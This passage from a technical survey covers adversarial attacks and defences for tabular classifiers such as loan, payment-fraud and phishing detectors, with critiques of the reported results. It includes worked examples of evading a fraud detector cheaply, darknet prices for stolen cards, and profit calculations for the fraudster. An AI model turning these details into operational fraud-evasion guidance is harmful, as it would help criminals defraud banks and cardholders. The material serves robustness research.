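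On the spam data, reshaped training did better than ordinary training even against ordinary L2 attacks. Part of the reason may be that equal average lengths still allow some longer changes. To test this, Erdemir and colleagues trained a third network on changes that satisfied both limits. With a training size of 0.3 and a PGD attack of 0.5, it caught 47.9% of attacks, compared with 30.5% for ordinary training and 61.8% for the Mahalanobis version. Ordinary training already allowed every change used to train the third network, so the shape of the set alone doesn't easily explain why ordinary training did worse.

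### Certificates for different shapes

Certification methods extend to the reshaped ball with little extra work. For a linear model and a diagonal Ω, an L2 attacker can raise the output by at most ε times the L2 norm of the weights, where each weight is first divided by its feature's entry in Ω. Erdemir and colleagues apply the same correction to a linear-programming bound for deep networks. For randomized smoothing, they add noise with covariance Σ instead of equal noise in every feature, so the guarantee covers a Mahalanobis ball.

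With the linear-programming method, they certified these shares of 1,000 spam accounts:

| Training | Certificate for the ordinary ball | Certificate for the Mahalanobis ball |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ball | 34.7% | 80.2% |
| Mahalanobis ball | 43.0% | 81.3% |

They conclude from this table that non-uniform limits give better certificates, but the two certificates cover different sets, and making a set smaller makes it easier to certify more rows. Using a nominal budget of 0.3 for both doesn't make the sets equally large. The result for correlation weights shows how much the scale matters. As the paper defines these weights, none exceeds 1, so the resulting set contains the whole ordinary ball and should be harder to certify. But the reported rate was 76.8%, so these runs probably used another scale.

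A fairer comparison uses the same certificate for both networks. Mahalanobis training raised the certified share by 8.3 percentage points for the ordinary ball but only 1.1 points for the Mahalanobis ball. With randomized smoothing, the share rose more, from 51.0% to 61.8% with equal noise and from 66.5% to 90.1% with noise shaped like the legitimate accounts.

### Measuring imperceptibility four ways

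In their 2024 experiments, He and colleagues measured imperceptibility without choosing a single distance. Proximity is the L2 or l-infinity distance, and sparsity is the number of changed columns. Deviation is the Mahalanobis distance between the altered row and the original. Sensitivity is the sum of the numeric changes, counted in standard deviations. Lower is better on all four. For logistic regression on German Credit, the averages were:

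| Measure | FGSM | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80.7% | 72.4% | 81.3% |
| Sparsity | 4.3 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Proximity (L2) | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Deviation | 0.152 | 0.154 | 0.211 |
| Sensitivity | 1.12 | 1.07 | 0.98 |

FGSM looks least perceptible on the first three measures but most perceptible on sensitivity, where DeepFool scores best. The four measures come with no rule for weighing one against another, so a bank can't use them alone to decide which attack to worry about.

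LowProFool did badly in these tests, which covered medical data with only numeric columns. On the Diabetes dataset with logistic regression, its average L2 distance was 0.75, against 0.27 for DeepFool and 0.19 for Carlini–Wagner. Its sensitivity of 1.35 was also the highest of the three. In one record, it raised a patient's glucose from 86 to 199 and body mass index from 30.2 to 67.1, which a doctor would notice. A second record ended at exactly the same two values, probably because the attack was stopped only by clipping to each column's range. LowProFool is supposed to limit changes to influential features, and these two have the most influence on this model. He and colleagues didn't report the weighted distance that LowProFool minimises, and a larger λ might have made the changes smaller.

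*TabAttackBench*, by He and colleagues, adds an outlier rate, the share of altered rows whose deviation exceeds a statistical cutoff. The cutoff is suited to a row's distance from the average of the data, but the formula applies it to the altered row's distance from the original row. Take one column with an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a cutoff of 1.96. A move from −1 to 1 counts as an outlier although both values are ordinary, and a move from 3 to 3.5 doesn't count although both values are beyond the cutoff. Erdemir and colleagues make a similar substitution. They argue that a small Mahalanobis distance makes a row realistic, but their proof computes the probability of the change, not of the altered row.

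The benchmark's ranking by success also differs from the 2024 ranking, in which DeepFool was the most effective attack overall. On the Adult and COMPAS data, FGSM, PGD and a variant of PGD without a random start, all limited in l-infinity, succeeded more often than DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. On a dataset of electricity prices, all of these attacks reached high success rates. In the later tests, the l-infinity attacks had budgets of up to 1, the full range of every column, and DeepFool had half as many steps as before, so the rankings partly reflect the settings.

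A 2025 attack by He, Stevens and colleagues counts as successful only if the altered row is plausible. It moves a row within a learned latent space, much as Mathov and colleagues use an embedding, and requires the result to stay within the distribution of the data, a test that at least applies to the altered row itself.

### What a reviewer can see

All the distances in this literature are measured from the original row, but a loan officer sees only the submitted form, with the false income already on it. Someone comparing two photographs or records can notice a difference, whereas the officer can only notice that the form looks odd or contradicts a payslip. A change from 60,000 to 80,000 is invisible if both are ordinary incomes, and a much smaller change can stand out if it puts the income just above the bank's threshold.

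Correlation with the label can also be a poor guide to what experts check. If the youngest and oldest applicants both default more often than the rest, age can have a correlation near zero, and LowProFool would treat it as a column that nobody reads. Staff may also verify a date of birth on every form, however little it predicts. Sharif and colleagues and Laidlaw and colleagues asked people what they saw in images, but Ballet and colleagues, Cartella and colleagues, and He and colleagues (2024) didn't ask loan officers or fraud investigators to look for altered rows. Their weights and measures therefore remain assumptions about what these experts notice.

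A row that stays in distribution can still be invalid. The average of a table's rows is the most typical row possible by Mahalanobis distance, but it may describe someone with 1.3 children. A row that looks typical can also violate a relationship between columns that the bank's software checks automatically.

Often no person reviews a transaction. Cartella and colleagues sent 44 altered fraudulent transactions to a fraud detection system in commercial use. It gave 35 of them a lower risk score than before they were altered and accepted six without a human check. For those six, it didn't matter whether an expert would have noticed the changes, and what the changes cost the fraudster would be a more useful measure.

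The idea is easier to defend where people do review the rows, as they do for many loans and for transactions that a model flags as risky. Reviewers can't verify everything, and a bank's records could show which fields they check. Suppose staff verify income on half of all forms and the address on 5%, that these checks are independent, and that a check always exposes a lie. An applicant who lies about both gets through with a probability of 0.5 × 0.95, or 47.5%. In general, if staff check field i with probability qᵢ, the attacker's risk of getting caught stays within a chosen limit when the sum of −log(1 − qᵢ) over the changed fields is small enough. This sum is a weighted count of changed columns, with a weight of 0.69 for income and 0.05 for the address.

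This measure keeps Ballet and colleagues' idea that some columns are safer to change, but it ignores the size of the change, because a reviewer with a payslip can detect an income misstated by 5,000 as easily as one misstated by 50,000. Size does matter if reviewers have no documents and can judge only whether an amount is believable. They would then compare it with what similar applicants earn, so the relevant distance is between the submitted row and other people's rows.

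## Payment fraud and attack budgets in money

A fraudster who wants to disguise a payment usually has to buy something, such as another stolen card or an email account. Kireev and colleagues therefore measure changes to a row by their cost in dollars. Early spam research also used attacker costs, but most researchers later dropped them in favour of norms. Kireev and colleagues return to these costs and add attacks and defences for current models.

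### Two kinds of budget

Let c(x, x′) be the price of turning row x into row x′. A cost-bounded attacker has a fixed budget ε and looks for any feasible row x′ with

f(x′) ≠ y and c(x, x′) ≤ ε

This is the norm-ball threat model with a price in place of the distance. It treats a $20 payment and a $2,000 payment alike, although no sensible fraudster would spend $30 to get the first one through. A utility-bounded attacker has no fixed budget but insists on a minimum profit τ:

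f(x′) ≠ y and g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

The gain g is what a successful attack earns, which for a fraudulent payment is its amount. If the attacker's changes don't affect the gain, the second condition becomes c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ, so each row has its own budget. With τ at $50, the fraudster would spend up to $150 disguising a $200 payment and wouldn't attempt a $40 one.

A price can apply directly to a switch between categories and can differ with the direction of the switch, unlike a norm. Because the price is in money, a defender can also compare it with what the attacker stands to gain.

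Kireev and colleagues assume that costs add across features:

c(x, x′) = c₁(x₁, x₁′) + c₂(x₂, x₂′) + … + cₙ(xₙ, xₙ′)

When the costs of each changed column are added together, an attacker who changes more columns pays more, which separate ranges for each feature can't represent. But the sum is too high when one purchase changes several columns. For example, buying another card may change both the card type and the issuing bank for a single price.

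### One payment and three prices

Their main example is IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of about 600,000 online transactions, some of them fraudulent. They let the attacker change three features and estimate the price of changing each one. Faking the device type with software costs $0.10. A new email address costs $0.20, mostly for the effort of registering it. To change the type of payment card, the attacker has to buy another stolen card, which cost about $20 on US darknet markets at the time.

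A greedy search looks for a cheap way to disguise a fraudulent payment. It tries every possible change to a single feature, divides the rise in the model's score by the price of the change, and makes the change with the best ratio. It repeats this until the model accepts the payment or the attacker's budget runs out. The attacker needs to see the model's scores but not its gradients, so the search works on trees as well as neural networks. Numeric features can take only values on a grid.

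Suppose a model gives a fraudulent payment of $200 a score of 0.20 for being legitimate, and accepts payments that score above 0.5. Suppose also that the three changes raise the score independently:

| Change | Price | Rise in score | Rise per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device type | $0.10 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Email domain | $0.20 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| Card type | $20 | 0.32 | 0.016 |

The search first changes the device, which raises the score to 0.25, and then the email domain, which raises it to 0.33. These two changes cost $0.30 together. Changing the card, the only feature left, raises the score to 0.65 and the total cost to $20.30. The payment passes, and the fraudster makes $179.70. On a $15 payment, the same changes would lose the fraudster $5.30. A cost-bounded attacker with a $30 budget would still make them, but a utility-bounded attacker would not.

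The card alone would have been enough, since it brings the score to 0.52 for $20. The greedy search overspends by only 1.5% here, but it would fail with a budget of exactly $20, because it would already have spent $0.30 before getting to the card.

The loss can be far larger if the features interact. Suppose the new email domain would be enough by itself, but no longer helps once the device has changed. If the search changes the device first, the attacker then has to buy the card as well, which brings the total to $20.10, when the email domain alone would have cost $0.20.

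### What the attacks cost and earn

Kireev and colleagues tested the search on logistic regression, XGBoost and TabNet, a neural network designed for tabular data. On average across the three models, the search succeeded on 45% of correctly classified transactions with a budget of $10 and 57% with a budget of $30.

Changing the device and the email domain costs $0.30 in total, and changing the card costs $20, so every budget from $0.30 to just below $20 buys the same changes. An attacker therefore needs only $0.30 to reach the 45%. A budget of $30 covers all three changes, so removing the limit shouldn't help the attacker further, but the paper lists 68% for unlimited spending. Wider searches in the same experiments found 56% and 57%, so the 68% is probably an error.

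The researchers used a slower exhaustive search to find the minimum cost of each attack. On TabNet, the greedy attacks cost an average of 1.03 times that minimum. Across all three models, the average was 1.80 times the minimum and the median was exactly the minimum, but a few attacks cost more than 100 times as much as necessary. An interaction like the one between device and email could produce such an expensive attack. The greedy search also succeeded more often, and found cheaper attacks, than a version of PGD adapted to the same prices.

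Nearly every test transaction could be disguised to fool TabNet, at an average profit of about $125. On the other models, the average profit could be as low as about $10. Disguising a transaction costs at most $20.30, so the transactions that yielded the $125 average must have been worth between $125 and about $145 on average. The profit therefore mostly reflects the size of the payments, and it assumes the fraudster keeps the full amount. Logistic regression was much harder to fool, with an attack success rate at least 50 percentage points below TabNet's, but it classified only 62% of transactions correctly even without an attack.

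The two kinds of attacker differ more on a dataset of Twitter accounts, where the task is to detect bots and the attacker can buy likes, retweets and older accounts. With $1,000 per account, the search disguised 80% of accounts, but only 22% could be disguised without a loss. The 22% figure depends on Kireev and colleagues' rough valuation of each account at one dollar per follower.

### Turning prices into a weighted L1 ball

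The greedy search is too slow for adversarial training because one attack needs thousands of queries to the model. Even at one second per row, a single pass through 100,000 rows would take 28 hours. Kireev and colleagues therefore train on a larger, simpler set of changes that PGD can search quickly. The simplified cost must never exceed the true cost, so that the set contains every row the attacker can afford.

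For a categorical feature, they start from the one-hot encoding, where every switch has an L1 size of 2. Half the L1 size is therefore 1 for any complete switch. Let m be the price of the cheapest switch available from the current category. The simplified cost is then

m · ½ · (L1 size of the change in the one-hot coordinates)

For a complete switch, this equals m, which is at most the true price. For a numeric feature, the simplified cost is the size of the change times a price per unit, with one price for increases and another for decreases. The sum over all features is a weighted L1 distance, in which a numeric feature's weight depends on the direction of the change.

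PGD must also return to this set after each step. The projection is the same as for the ordinary L1 ball, except that it shrinks expensive coordinates faster. Suppose two numeric features cost $1 and $2 per unit, the attack proposes changes of 3 and 2 units, and the budget is $4. The proposal costs $7, so the projection reduces the first change by 0.6 units and the second by twice as much, 1.2. This leaves changes of 2.4 and 0.8 units, which cost exactly $4.

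The simplification allows many changes that no attacker could make. With $10, an attacker can't buy a $20 card, but the training attack can move halfway, to a payment made half with one card type and half with another. The simplification also prices every switch at the price of the cheapest one. The set doesn't keep one-hot coordinates between 0 and 1 either, so at $0.20 per switch, a $10 budget allows the coordinates for the email domain to change by a total of 100. A model that withstands all these changes is also safe against the real attacker, but it may lose accuracy by resisting changes that can't happen.

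### When each step costs more than the last

Some prices aren't proportional to the size of the change. To raise a credit score, a borrower can pay someone with an excellent record to share a credit account, a practice known as piggybacking. Kireev and colleagues assume that each such deal costs $10,000 and moves the score halfway to its maximum of 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 then costs the same as going from 0.9 to 0.95, although the first change is five times as large. In general, the cost is

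$10,000 · |log₂(1 − x) − log₂(1 − x′)|

The weighted L1 ball can handle this if the model's input is log₂(1 − x) instead of x, because the cost is proportional to distance on that scale. More generally, using ψ(x) as the input works for any cost of the form K · |ψ(x) − ψ(x′)|, where ψ is an invertible function.

In their general description, Kireev and colleagues give the inverse of ψ instead of ψ itself, suggesting ln x for a cost based on eˣ. On the ln x scale, moving from 1 to 2 is the same distance as moving from 2 to 4, but under the eˣ cost the second move is about ten times as expensive. They use the correct form for credit scores.

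### Defending large payments more than small ones

Training against a cost-bounded attacker uses the same budget for every row. Training against a utility-bounded attacker differs only in the budget, which is g(x) − τ, or zero if that is negative, so rows worth more to the attacker get a larger budget.

A simple alternative to any such defence is a model that uses no features the attacker can change, so the attacks have no effect on it. Kireev and colleagues use this model as a baseline, and a defence that is less accurate than the baseline isn't worth having.

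| Accuracy without an attack | Twitter bots | IEEE-CIS | Home Credit loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 77.5% | 75.5% | 68.0% |
| All changeable features removed | 77.3% | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| Random guessing | 56.6% | 50.0% | 50.1% |

On the Twitter data, removing the features lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points, so the researchers didn't train a defence there. On IEEE-CIS, removing the three features lowers accuracy by seven points. Training with small budgets kept some of that accuracy and stopped attackers who spent no more than the training budget. With a $30 budget, accuracy fell so far that removing the features was better. This is expected, because a fraudster with $30 can set all three features to any value, so using them can't improve a robust model's accuracy.

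The two defences differ more on the Home Credit data. An applicant can change 28 of the 33 features, at prices from $0.10 for applying at another hour to $10,000 for each piggybacking deal. Temporarily transferring a car costs $100, and a forged diploma costs $1,000. The attacker gains the amount of the loan, and attacks on undefended models earned between $400,000 and $600,000 on average.

Cost-bounded training hardly helped against an attacker seeking profit, and with some budgets the attacker's average profit went up. Loan size probably explains much of this. The listed training budgets stop at $10,000, but someone applying for a $600,000 loan who would accept a $10,000 profit can spend $590,000.

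Training against utility-bounded attackers reduced their success and profit, and it also helped against cost-bounded attackers. Even training only against attackers who want a profit of at least $1 million reduced attack success by 40%, with no loss of accuracy. Kireev and colleagues recommend utility-bounded training when the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants.

The rise in profit under cost-bounded training is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers average profit over successful attacks only. Suppose an attacker can get two loans, with profits of $100,000 and $900,000. A defence that blocks the smaller loan raises the average profit from $500,000 to $900,000, even though it reduces the bank's total loss. The results still show that the training failed to protect large loans, which is a serious problem.

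In another experiment on IEEE-CIS, the fraudster could also raise the payment amount, at a cost of $1 for each extra dollar. Each extra dollar also adds $1 to the gain, so raising the amount doesn't change the profit and only helps the fraudster evade detection. The training had assumed that the amount was fixed. Utility-bounded training still made every model more robust, but models trained against more demanding attackers were sometimes more robust than the utility-bounded ones.

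### Carrying robustness over to decision trees

These defences need gradients, so they don't work on the tree models that banks often prefer. In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) found a way to train a neural network and transfer its robustness to trees.

They first replaced the single price per feature with a matrix that lists the price of changing each value to each other value. On IEEE-CIS, a Yahoo email address costs $0.12 from an online shop, while an EarthLink address costs $50 because the buyer has to subscribe to an internet provider. New users can't get rr.com addresses, so their price is infinite. The price can also depend on the direction of the change. In a dataset of fraudulent bank account applications, switching from a paid email address to a free one costs $0.10, and switching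 back costs $10.

These details are useful to the model. A payment from an expensive address is probably legitimate, and a fraudster with a few dollars can't imitate it. The earlier simplification loses this information because it charges the lowest price for every switch. The new one gives each category's coordinate its own price, with zero for the current category, so a complete switch costs exactly the amount in the matrix, without the factor of one half. It also requires the coordinates of each feature to be non-negative and add up to 1. To satisfy both this rule and the budget, PGD projects onto one and then the other several times, with a correction at each pass.

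Models trained with the new method were more accurate than those trained with the old one, both with and without attacks, on all three datasets tested. On IEEE-CIS with a $10 budget, the new method raised TabNet's robust accuracy from 40.1% to 72.6% but lowered its clean accuracy from 79.0% to 74.9%.

To help trees, the researchers use the network's first layer, which turns each category into an embedding. The method has three steps:

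1. Train the embeddings on attacked rows and the rest of the network on ordinary rows, in alternation. This puts the work of resisting attacks on the embeddings.
2. Merge embeddings that lie very close together into their average.
3. Train a tree model in the usual way on the merged embeddings.

The second step, merging, matters because a tree can place a threshold between two embeddings however close they are. Once two email domains share an embedding, the tree can't separate them, and a fraudster gains nothing by switching between them. On the bank account data, boosted stumps had a robust accuracy of 48.3% without merging and 70.9% with it. Merging random embeddings didn't help.

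The table shows accuracy in percent. LightGBM is a widely used package for boosted trees.

| Data and budget | Model | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Robust embeddings, clean | Robust embeddings, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS, $10 | Random forest | 83.6 | 48.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| IEEE-CIS, $10 | LightGBM | 81.2 | 53.9 | 79.3 | 78.5 |
| Bank account applications, $1 | LightGBM | 74.1 | 49.2 | 68.1 | 67.5 |
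| Simulated card payments, $100 | LightGBM | 83.1 | 69.9 | 79.6 | 72.5 |

On IEEE-CIS, the forest lost 2.6 points of clean accuracy, and the attacks then had no effect on it. On the simulated card payments, LightGBM lost 3.5 points of clean accuracy to gain 2.6 under attack, which is worthwhile only if attacks are common. The researchers don't report how these models perform without the changeable features, so it is unclear how much of the benefit would have come from simply dropping those columns. They also balanced all three datasets between fraud and legitimate cases. In the full IEEE-CIS data, only 3.5% of transactions are fraudulent, and a detector that wrongly flagged a fifth of the legitimate ones would be hard to use.

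### Counting changed attributes

Many researchers who work on categorical data limit the number of attributes an attacker may change instead of using prices. *AdvCat* (2022) explains that a smooth norm ball around a row makes no sense for categories, and describes an earlier attack that greedily adds changed features one at a time. Counting changed attributes requires no research into prices, and is the L0 measure applied to columns instead of one-hot coordinates.

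In *Attack-free Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Robustness on Categorical Data*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024) measure how sensitive a model is to each attribute and add a term to the training loss that penalizes high sensitivity. This avoids the slow search for attacks that training on attacked rows requires. Compared with the best earlier robust training methods, the method raised accuracy under attack by about 0.4% to 12.2% on average, most clearly on data with many dimensions.

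With the three prices on IEEE-CIS, counting changed attributes ranks the attacks in the wrong order of cost. A limit of one attribute lets a fraudster change the card for $20 but not the device and email domain together for $0.30. A limit of two allows either attack. No limit on the count describes a fraudster with $10, who can afford to change the device and email domain but not the card. Counting works better when all changes take about the same effort, or when the defender doesn't know what any of them cost.

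### Who sets the prices

A bank that wants to use these methods has to find out what criminals pay. Kireev and colleagues took some of their prices from darknet markets and made up others for illustration, including the $10,000 for piggybacking. They expect attackers to know their own costs, but admit that defenders may not know them.

They answer that the defender needs only a lower bound on the cost of each change. If every change costs at least as much as the defender assumed, the real attacker can't afford any row that the training didn't cover. The argument holds only if the model withstands everything within the assumed budget and the defender doesn't underestimate the attacker's budget or, in the utility-bounded version, the attacker's gain.

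A very low bound is safe but reduces accuracy. If the bank assumed a stolen card cost $0.20 instead of $20, a training attacker with $1 could change all three features, and the model would have to ignore them. Its accuracy on IEEE-CIS would then fall to about 68.5%.

The bound is lower than list prices imply because fraudsters can reuse what they buy. A $20 card used for ten payments costs $2 per payment, and software that fakes a device works for any number of payments. The right price for a card therefore depends on how soon the bank blocks it.

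Separate prices don't capture all of an attack's effects. Fraud detectors often use summaries of a customer's recent behaviour, such as the average amount spent in a week, and changing one payment also changes these summaries. The fraudster doesn't choose or pay for these changes separately, and some of them may reveal the fraud. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2025) trains extra models to estimate how each attack changes the summaries, because recomputing them during training can take too long.

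### Testing the effect of wrong prices

Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, weighted changes to fake websites by time instead of money, and varied the weights to test their effect. A change the attacker can make within a day, such as altering a link, counts as one unit, and one that takes weeks, such as building up traffic, counts as four. With these weights, the median site needed only two units of change to evade any of four models, from logistic regression to XGBoost.

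For one of the boosted tree models, doubling the prices of the quick changes doubled the median to four, and the attacks still relied mostly on the same three features. Doubling or halving the prices of the slow changes did not affect the median, because attackers rarely needed those changes. Multiplying every price by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 left the median at two. A defender who knows which changes are cheap can therefore misestimate the prices of the others by a wide margin and still identify the weak points.

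These tests repriced attacks on models that stayed the same. They don't show how well a model trained with wrong prices would do.

Allagan and colleagues also argue that choosing a different model can't fix the problem. If at least half of the detected sites can escape detection through a single change at the lowest price, the median cost can't be above that price. This is true almost by definition, but whether half of the sites can escape depends on the model. A model that ignored the features that are cheap to change wouldn't meet the condition, although it would probably also detect fewer sites.

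### When honest people change their features too

Strategic classification is the study of people who change their features to win a favourable decision, such as a loan or a university place. Many of them deserve that decision, which undermines the lower-bound answer.

Suppose applicants who would repay a loan have a score of 10 and those who would default have a score of 8. The bank believes that everyone can afford to raise their score by 3 points, so it sets the threshold at 12. Reliable applicants reach 13 and get the loan, while the others reach only 11. If raising a score is cheaper than the bank thought and people can afford 5 points, the unreliable applicants reach 13 and get loans too. If it is more expensive and people can afford only 1 point, the reliable applicants reach only 11 and the bank turns everyone away. A bank that assumes low prices to be safe would set a higher threshold,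 which makes it more likely to turn away reliable applicants.

In this example the threshold works as long as people can raise their scores by at least 2 points but less than 4. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, prove that there may be no such margin. For any two different sets of relative prices, they construct data on which a perfect classifier exists for each set, but every classifier that is perfect under the assumed prices misclassifies half of the cases under the true ones. They chose the data to make the pricing error as harmful as possible, so the same error may do less harm on real data. But a defender who knows nothing about the data can't assume that a nearly correct price is good enough.

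When the true prices are unknown, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld propose writing down a set of plausible prices and finding the classifier whose worst error over the set is lowest. The set has to contain the true prices but should be no wider than necessary, since a larger set slows training and adds bad cases to guard against. Earlier researchers instead let the decision-maker deploy a series of classifiers and learn from how people respond. A bank that updates its fraud detector regularly could do this, but it would lose money in every round where the detector did badly. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld are concerned with decisions such as financial regulation, where there may be only one attempt.

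Prices that are correct at first may become wrong because the classifier can change them. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) gives the example of American colleges that stopped requiring admission tests during the COVID-19 pandemic. Demand and prices for test preparation fell, and applicants spent more on essay coaching and other activities. The paper models two rounds of decisions, in which the first classifier affects the range of possible prices in the second round. In its experiments, a decision-maker who took this effect into account did slightly worse in the first round but had a lower total loss, partly because its choices made gaming more expensive later. A fraud detector might also change prices. If it began to treat one type of card as less risky, stolen cards of that type would probably become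 more expensive.

### Fraud tests without prices

Difficulties like these may be one reason why prices haven't replaced norms, even in work on fraud. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) use an l-infinity budget of 0.1 on standardised features to compare attacks on four financial datasets. They call this a stress test, not a model of what attacks cost, and leave budgets in money to future work.

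They do specify which features an attacker can change, which is much easier to find out than a price. On IEEE-CIS, attacks that had to keep every category valid averaged 94 successful and valid rows per run. When the attacker could change only the features a fraudster might control, the average fell to four.

That result isn't directly comparable with the much worse 45% success rate for thirty cents on the same dataset, because the two tests cover different attacks. An l-infinity budget of 0.1 is too small to switch any one-hot category, so the attacker in FraudBench can't change the device, the email domain or the card. Those are the three features that the fraudster changes in the main experiments of Kireev and colleagues.

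## Loan and phishing data with rules between columns

The l-infinity budget in FraudBench keeps each change small, but a small change can still produce an impossible row. If the total debt on a loan application no longer matches the sum of the separate debts, the bank's software may reject the form before the model's prediction matters. Some researchers have therefore kept a simple norm and added a feasible set.

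Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, define this set with four kinds of rule:

- Fixed columns are those the attacker can't change, such as an interest rate that the lender sets.
- Ranges give the lowest and highest value a column may hold. For the loan data, these are the extremes in the training rows.
- Types determine whether a column holds any number, only whole numbers, or one of several categories.
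- Relations tie columns together, as when a total must equal the sum of its parts.

An altered row x′ must obey all the rules, written together as Ω, and also stay within the budget:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and x′ obeys Ω

Relations can use arithmetic and comparisons, joined by "and" or "or". In the phishing data, for example, the host name can't be longer than the whole web address, and an address that contains "http" must also contain a slash. A relation can also refer to the original row, so it can let an attacker add network connections but not remove any.

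### Breaking and repairing one loan row

Suppose a bank has the rules in the table below, and an attack changes every value in a loan application by 1% of its column's range. The l-infinity size of the change is 0.01.

| Column | Range and rule | Original | After the step | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card debt | 0 to 40,000 | 4,000 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| Car loan | 0 to 40,000 | 8,000 | 7,600 | 7,600 |
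| Total debt | 0 to 60,000; card debt plus car loan | 12,000 | 11,400 | 11,200 |
| Income | 0 to 200,000 | 60,000 | 62,000 | 62,000 |
| Debt as a share of income | 0% to 100%; total debt divided by income | 20% | 19% | 18.1% |
| Open accounts | 0 to 40; whole number | 5 | 4.6 | 5 |
| Interest rate | 5% to 25%; fixed | 12% | 11.8% | 12% |

After the step, the two debts add up to 11,200, but the total is 11,400. The share of income is also wrong, and the applicant has 4.6 accounts. The interest rate has changed too, although only the lender can change it. The repair recalculates the total and then the share, rounds the number of accounts, and restores the original interest rate.

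The repaired row is valid but exceeds the budget of 0.01, because total debt has fallen by 1.3% of its range and debt's share of income by 1.9%. An attack has to check the distance again after each repair. To stay within the budget, the two debts together can fall by at most 600. Income then can't rise at all, because the share has already fallen by a full percentage point. The l-infinity box is convenient for images and decision trees because each feature can change independently, but the rules between columns prevent that here.

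### Turning rules into penalties

An earlier attack from the same research group, CPGD (constrained projected gradient descent), turns each rule into a penalty. The penalty is zero if the row obeys the rule and otherwise measures how far it is from obeying it. For total debt, it could be the gap between the total and the sum of its parts, which is 200 after the step above. CPGD then follows the gradient to raise

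L(x′, y) − (sum of all penalties)

where L is the model's loss. On the loan data, it left the accuracy of all five neural networks tested unchanged. Simonetto and colleagues suspected that its fixed schedule of step sizes was partly to blame, and that it got stuck among invalid rows. Their replacement, CAPGD (the added A stands for "adaptive"), differs in four ways:

- It starts once from the original row and once from a random point within the budget.
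- It carries part of each step over into the next one.
- After each step, it recalculates every column that a rule defines by an equation, such as total debt.
- At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the score, or if the best score has stopped improving.

Leaving out the repair weakened the attack only on the loan data. The adaptive step size made a difference of up to 32.1 percentage points, for a network that predicts whether intensive-care patients survive.

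The group's other attack, MOEVA, uses a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of altered rows, combines and mutates them, and selects those that best meet three goals: a low predicted probability for the correct class, a short distance from the original, and small penalties. It needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on decision trees, but it is slow. With the settings used here, it creates 100 new rows in each of 100 generations for every row it attacks.

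CAA (constrained adaptive attack) runs CAPGD first, then uses MOEVA only on the rows where CAPGD failed, which made it up to five times faster than MOEVA alone.

### How far accuracy falls

The loan data covers 1.2 million loans from the lending platform Lending Club. Borrowers didn't repay about a fifth of them. Simonetto and colleagues treat the 19 features that Lending Club controls as fixed. They attack only bad loans that the model has correctly flagged, with an L2 budget of 0.5. The table shows the share of bad loans that five kinds of neural network for tabular data still flagged after the attack.

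| Network | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 27.1% | 10.7% | 7.9% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 55.5% | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 6.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The five networks perform almost equally well without an attack, but only STG holds up under one. STG learns to ignore some of its input features, so it may depend less on those that the attacker can change. CAA doesn't always find the worst case. A search that Kireev and colleagues also used lowered STG's figure slightly further, to 53.0%, although it was much less effective than CAA against the other four networks.

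CAA lowered detection from 92.5–94.4% to 8.9–58.0% on a dataset of 11,430 phishing and legitimate web addresses. On the intensive-care data, it lowered detection to 5.3–63.8%. CAPGD had no effect on a fourth dataset, which contains botnet traffic and has 360 rules. Only the search attacks worked there.

Earlier gradient attacks almost never produced valid rows. Across all datasets and networks, LowProFool, which weights features by importance, succeeded on 3 rows, and CPGD succeeded on 132. CAPGD succeeded on all of these and 6,597 others.

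These figures depend on the list of rules as well as the model, because a row that breaks a rule counts as a failed attack. If the list omits a real rule, some attacks count as successful even though their rows couldn't exist, and the model looks weaker than it is. If the list includes a rule that real rows can break, some real attacks count as failures, and the model looks stronger than it is.

### TabularBench and the effect of checking rules

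*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) turns this test into a public benchmark with a leaderboard, like RobustBench for images. It adds a malware dataset to the other four and uses the same five kinds of network. It includes each kind with and without adversarial training, and with either no synthetic training rows or rows added by one of six methods, which gives 70 models per dataset.

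The benchmark also tests each model with an attack that doesn't know the rules. For networks with ordinary training, the shares of phishing addresses still caught were:

| Network | No attack | Attack that ignores the rules | Attack that uses the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 93.6% | 82.5% | 8.9% |
| RLN | 94.4% | 90.1% | 10.8% |
| VIME | 92.5% | 53.3% | 49.5% |
| STG | 93.3% | 59.6% | 58.0% |
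| TabNet | 93.4% | 29.9% | 11.0% |

RLN looks like the safest choice under the attack that ignores the rules but is the second weakest under the attack that follows them. This is probably because most of the rows that fooled it in the first attack were invalid and so didn't count. On the loan data, the attack that ignores the rules had no measurable effect on any ordinary network. After adversarial training, the two attacks gave almost the same results on the phishing data. RLN, for example, caught 56.6% under one and 56.2% under the other.

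Adversarial training usually helped, and adding synthetic rows often helped further. Of the methods for generating these rows, CTGAN, a neural generator for tables, gave the best results without an attack. Cutmix, the simplest method, mixes the features of two rows from the same class. It was most often the best under attack, coming first in 7 of 20 combinations of dataset and network.

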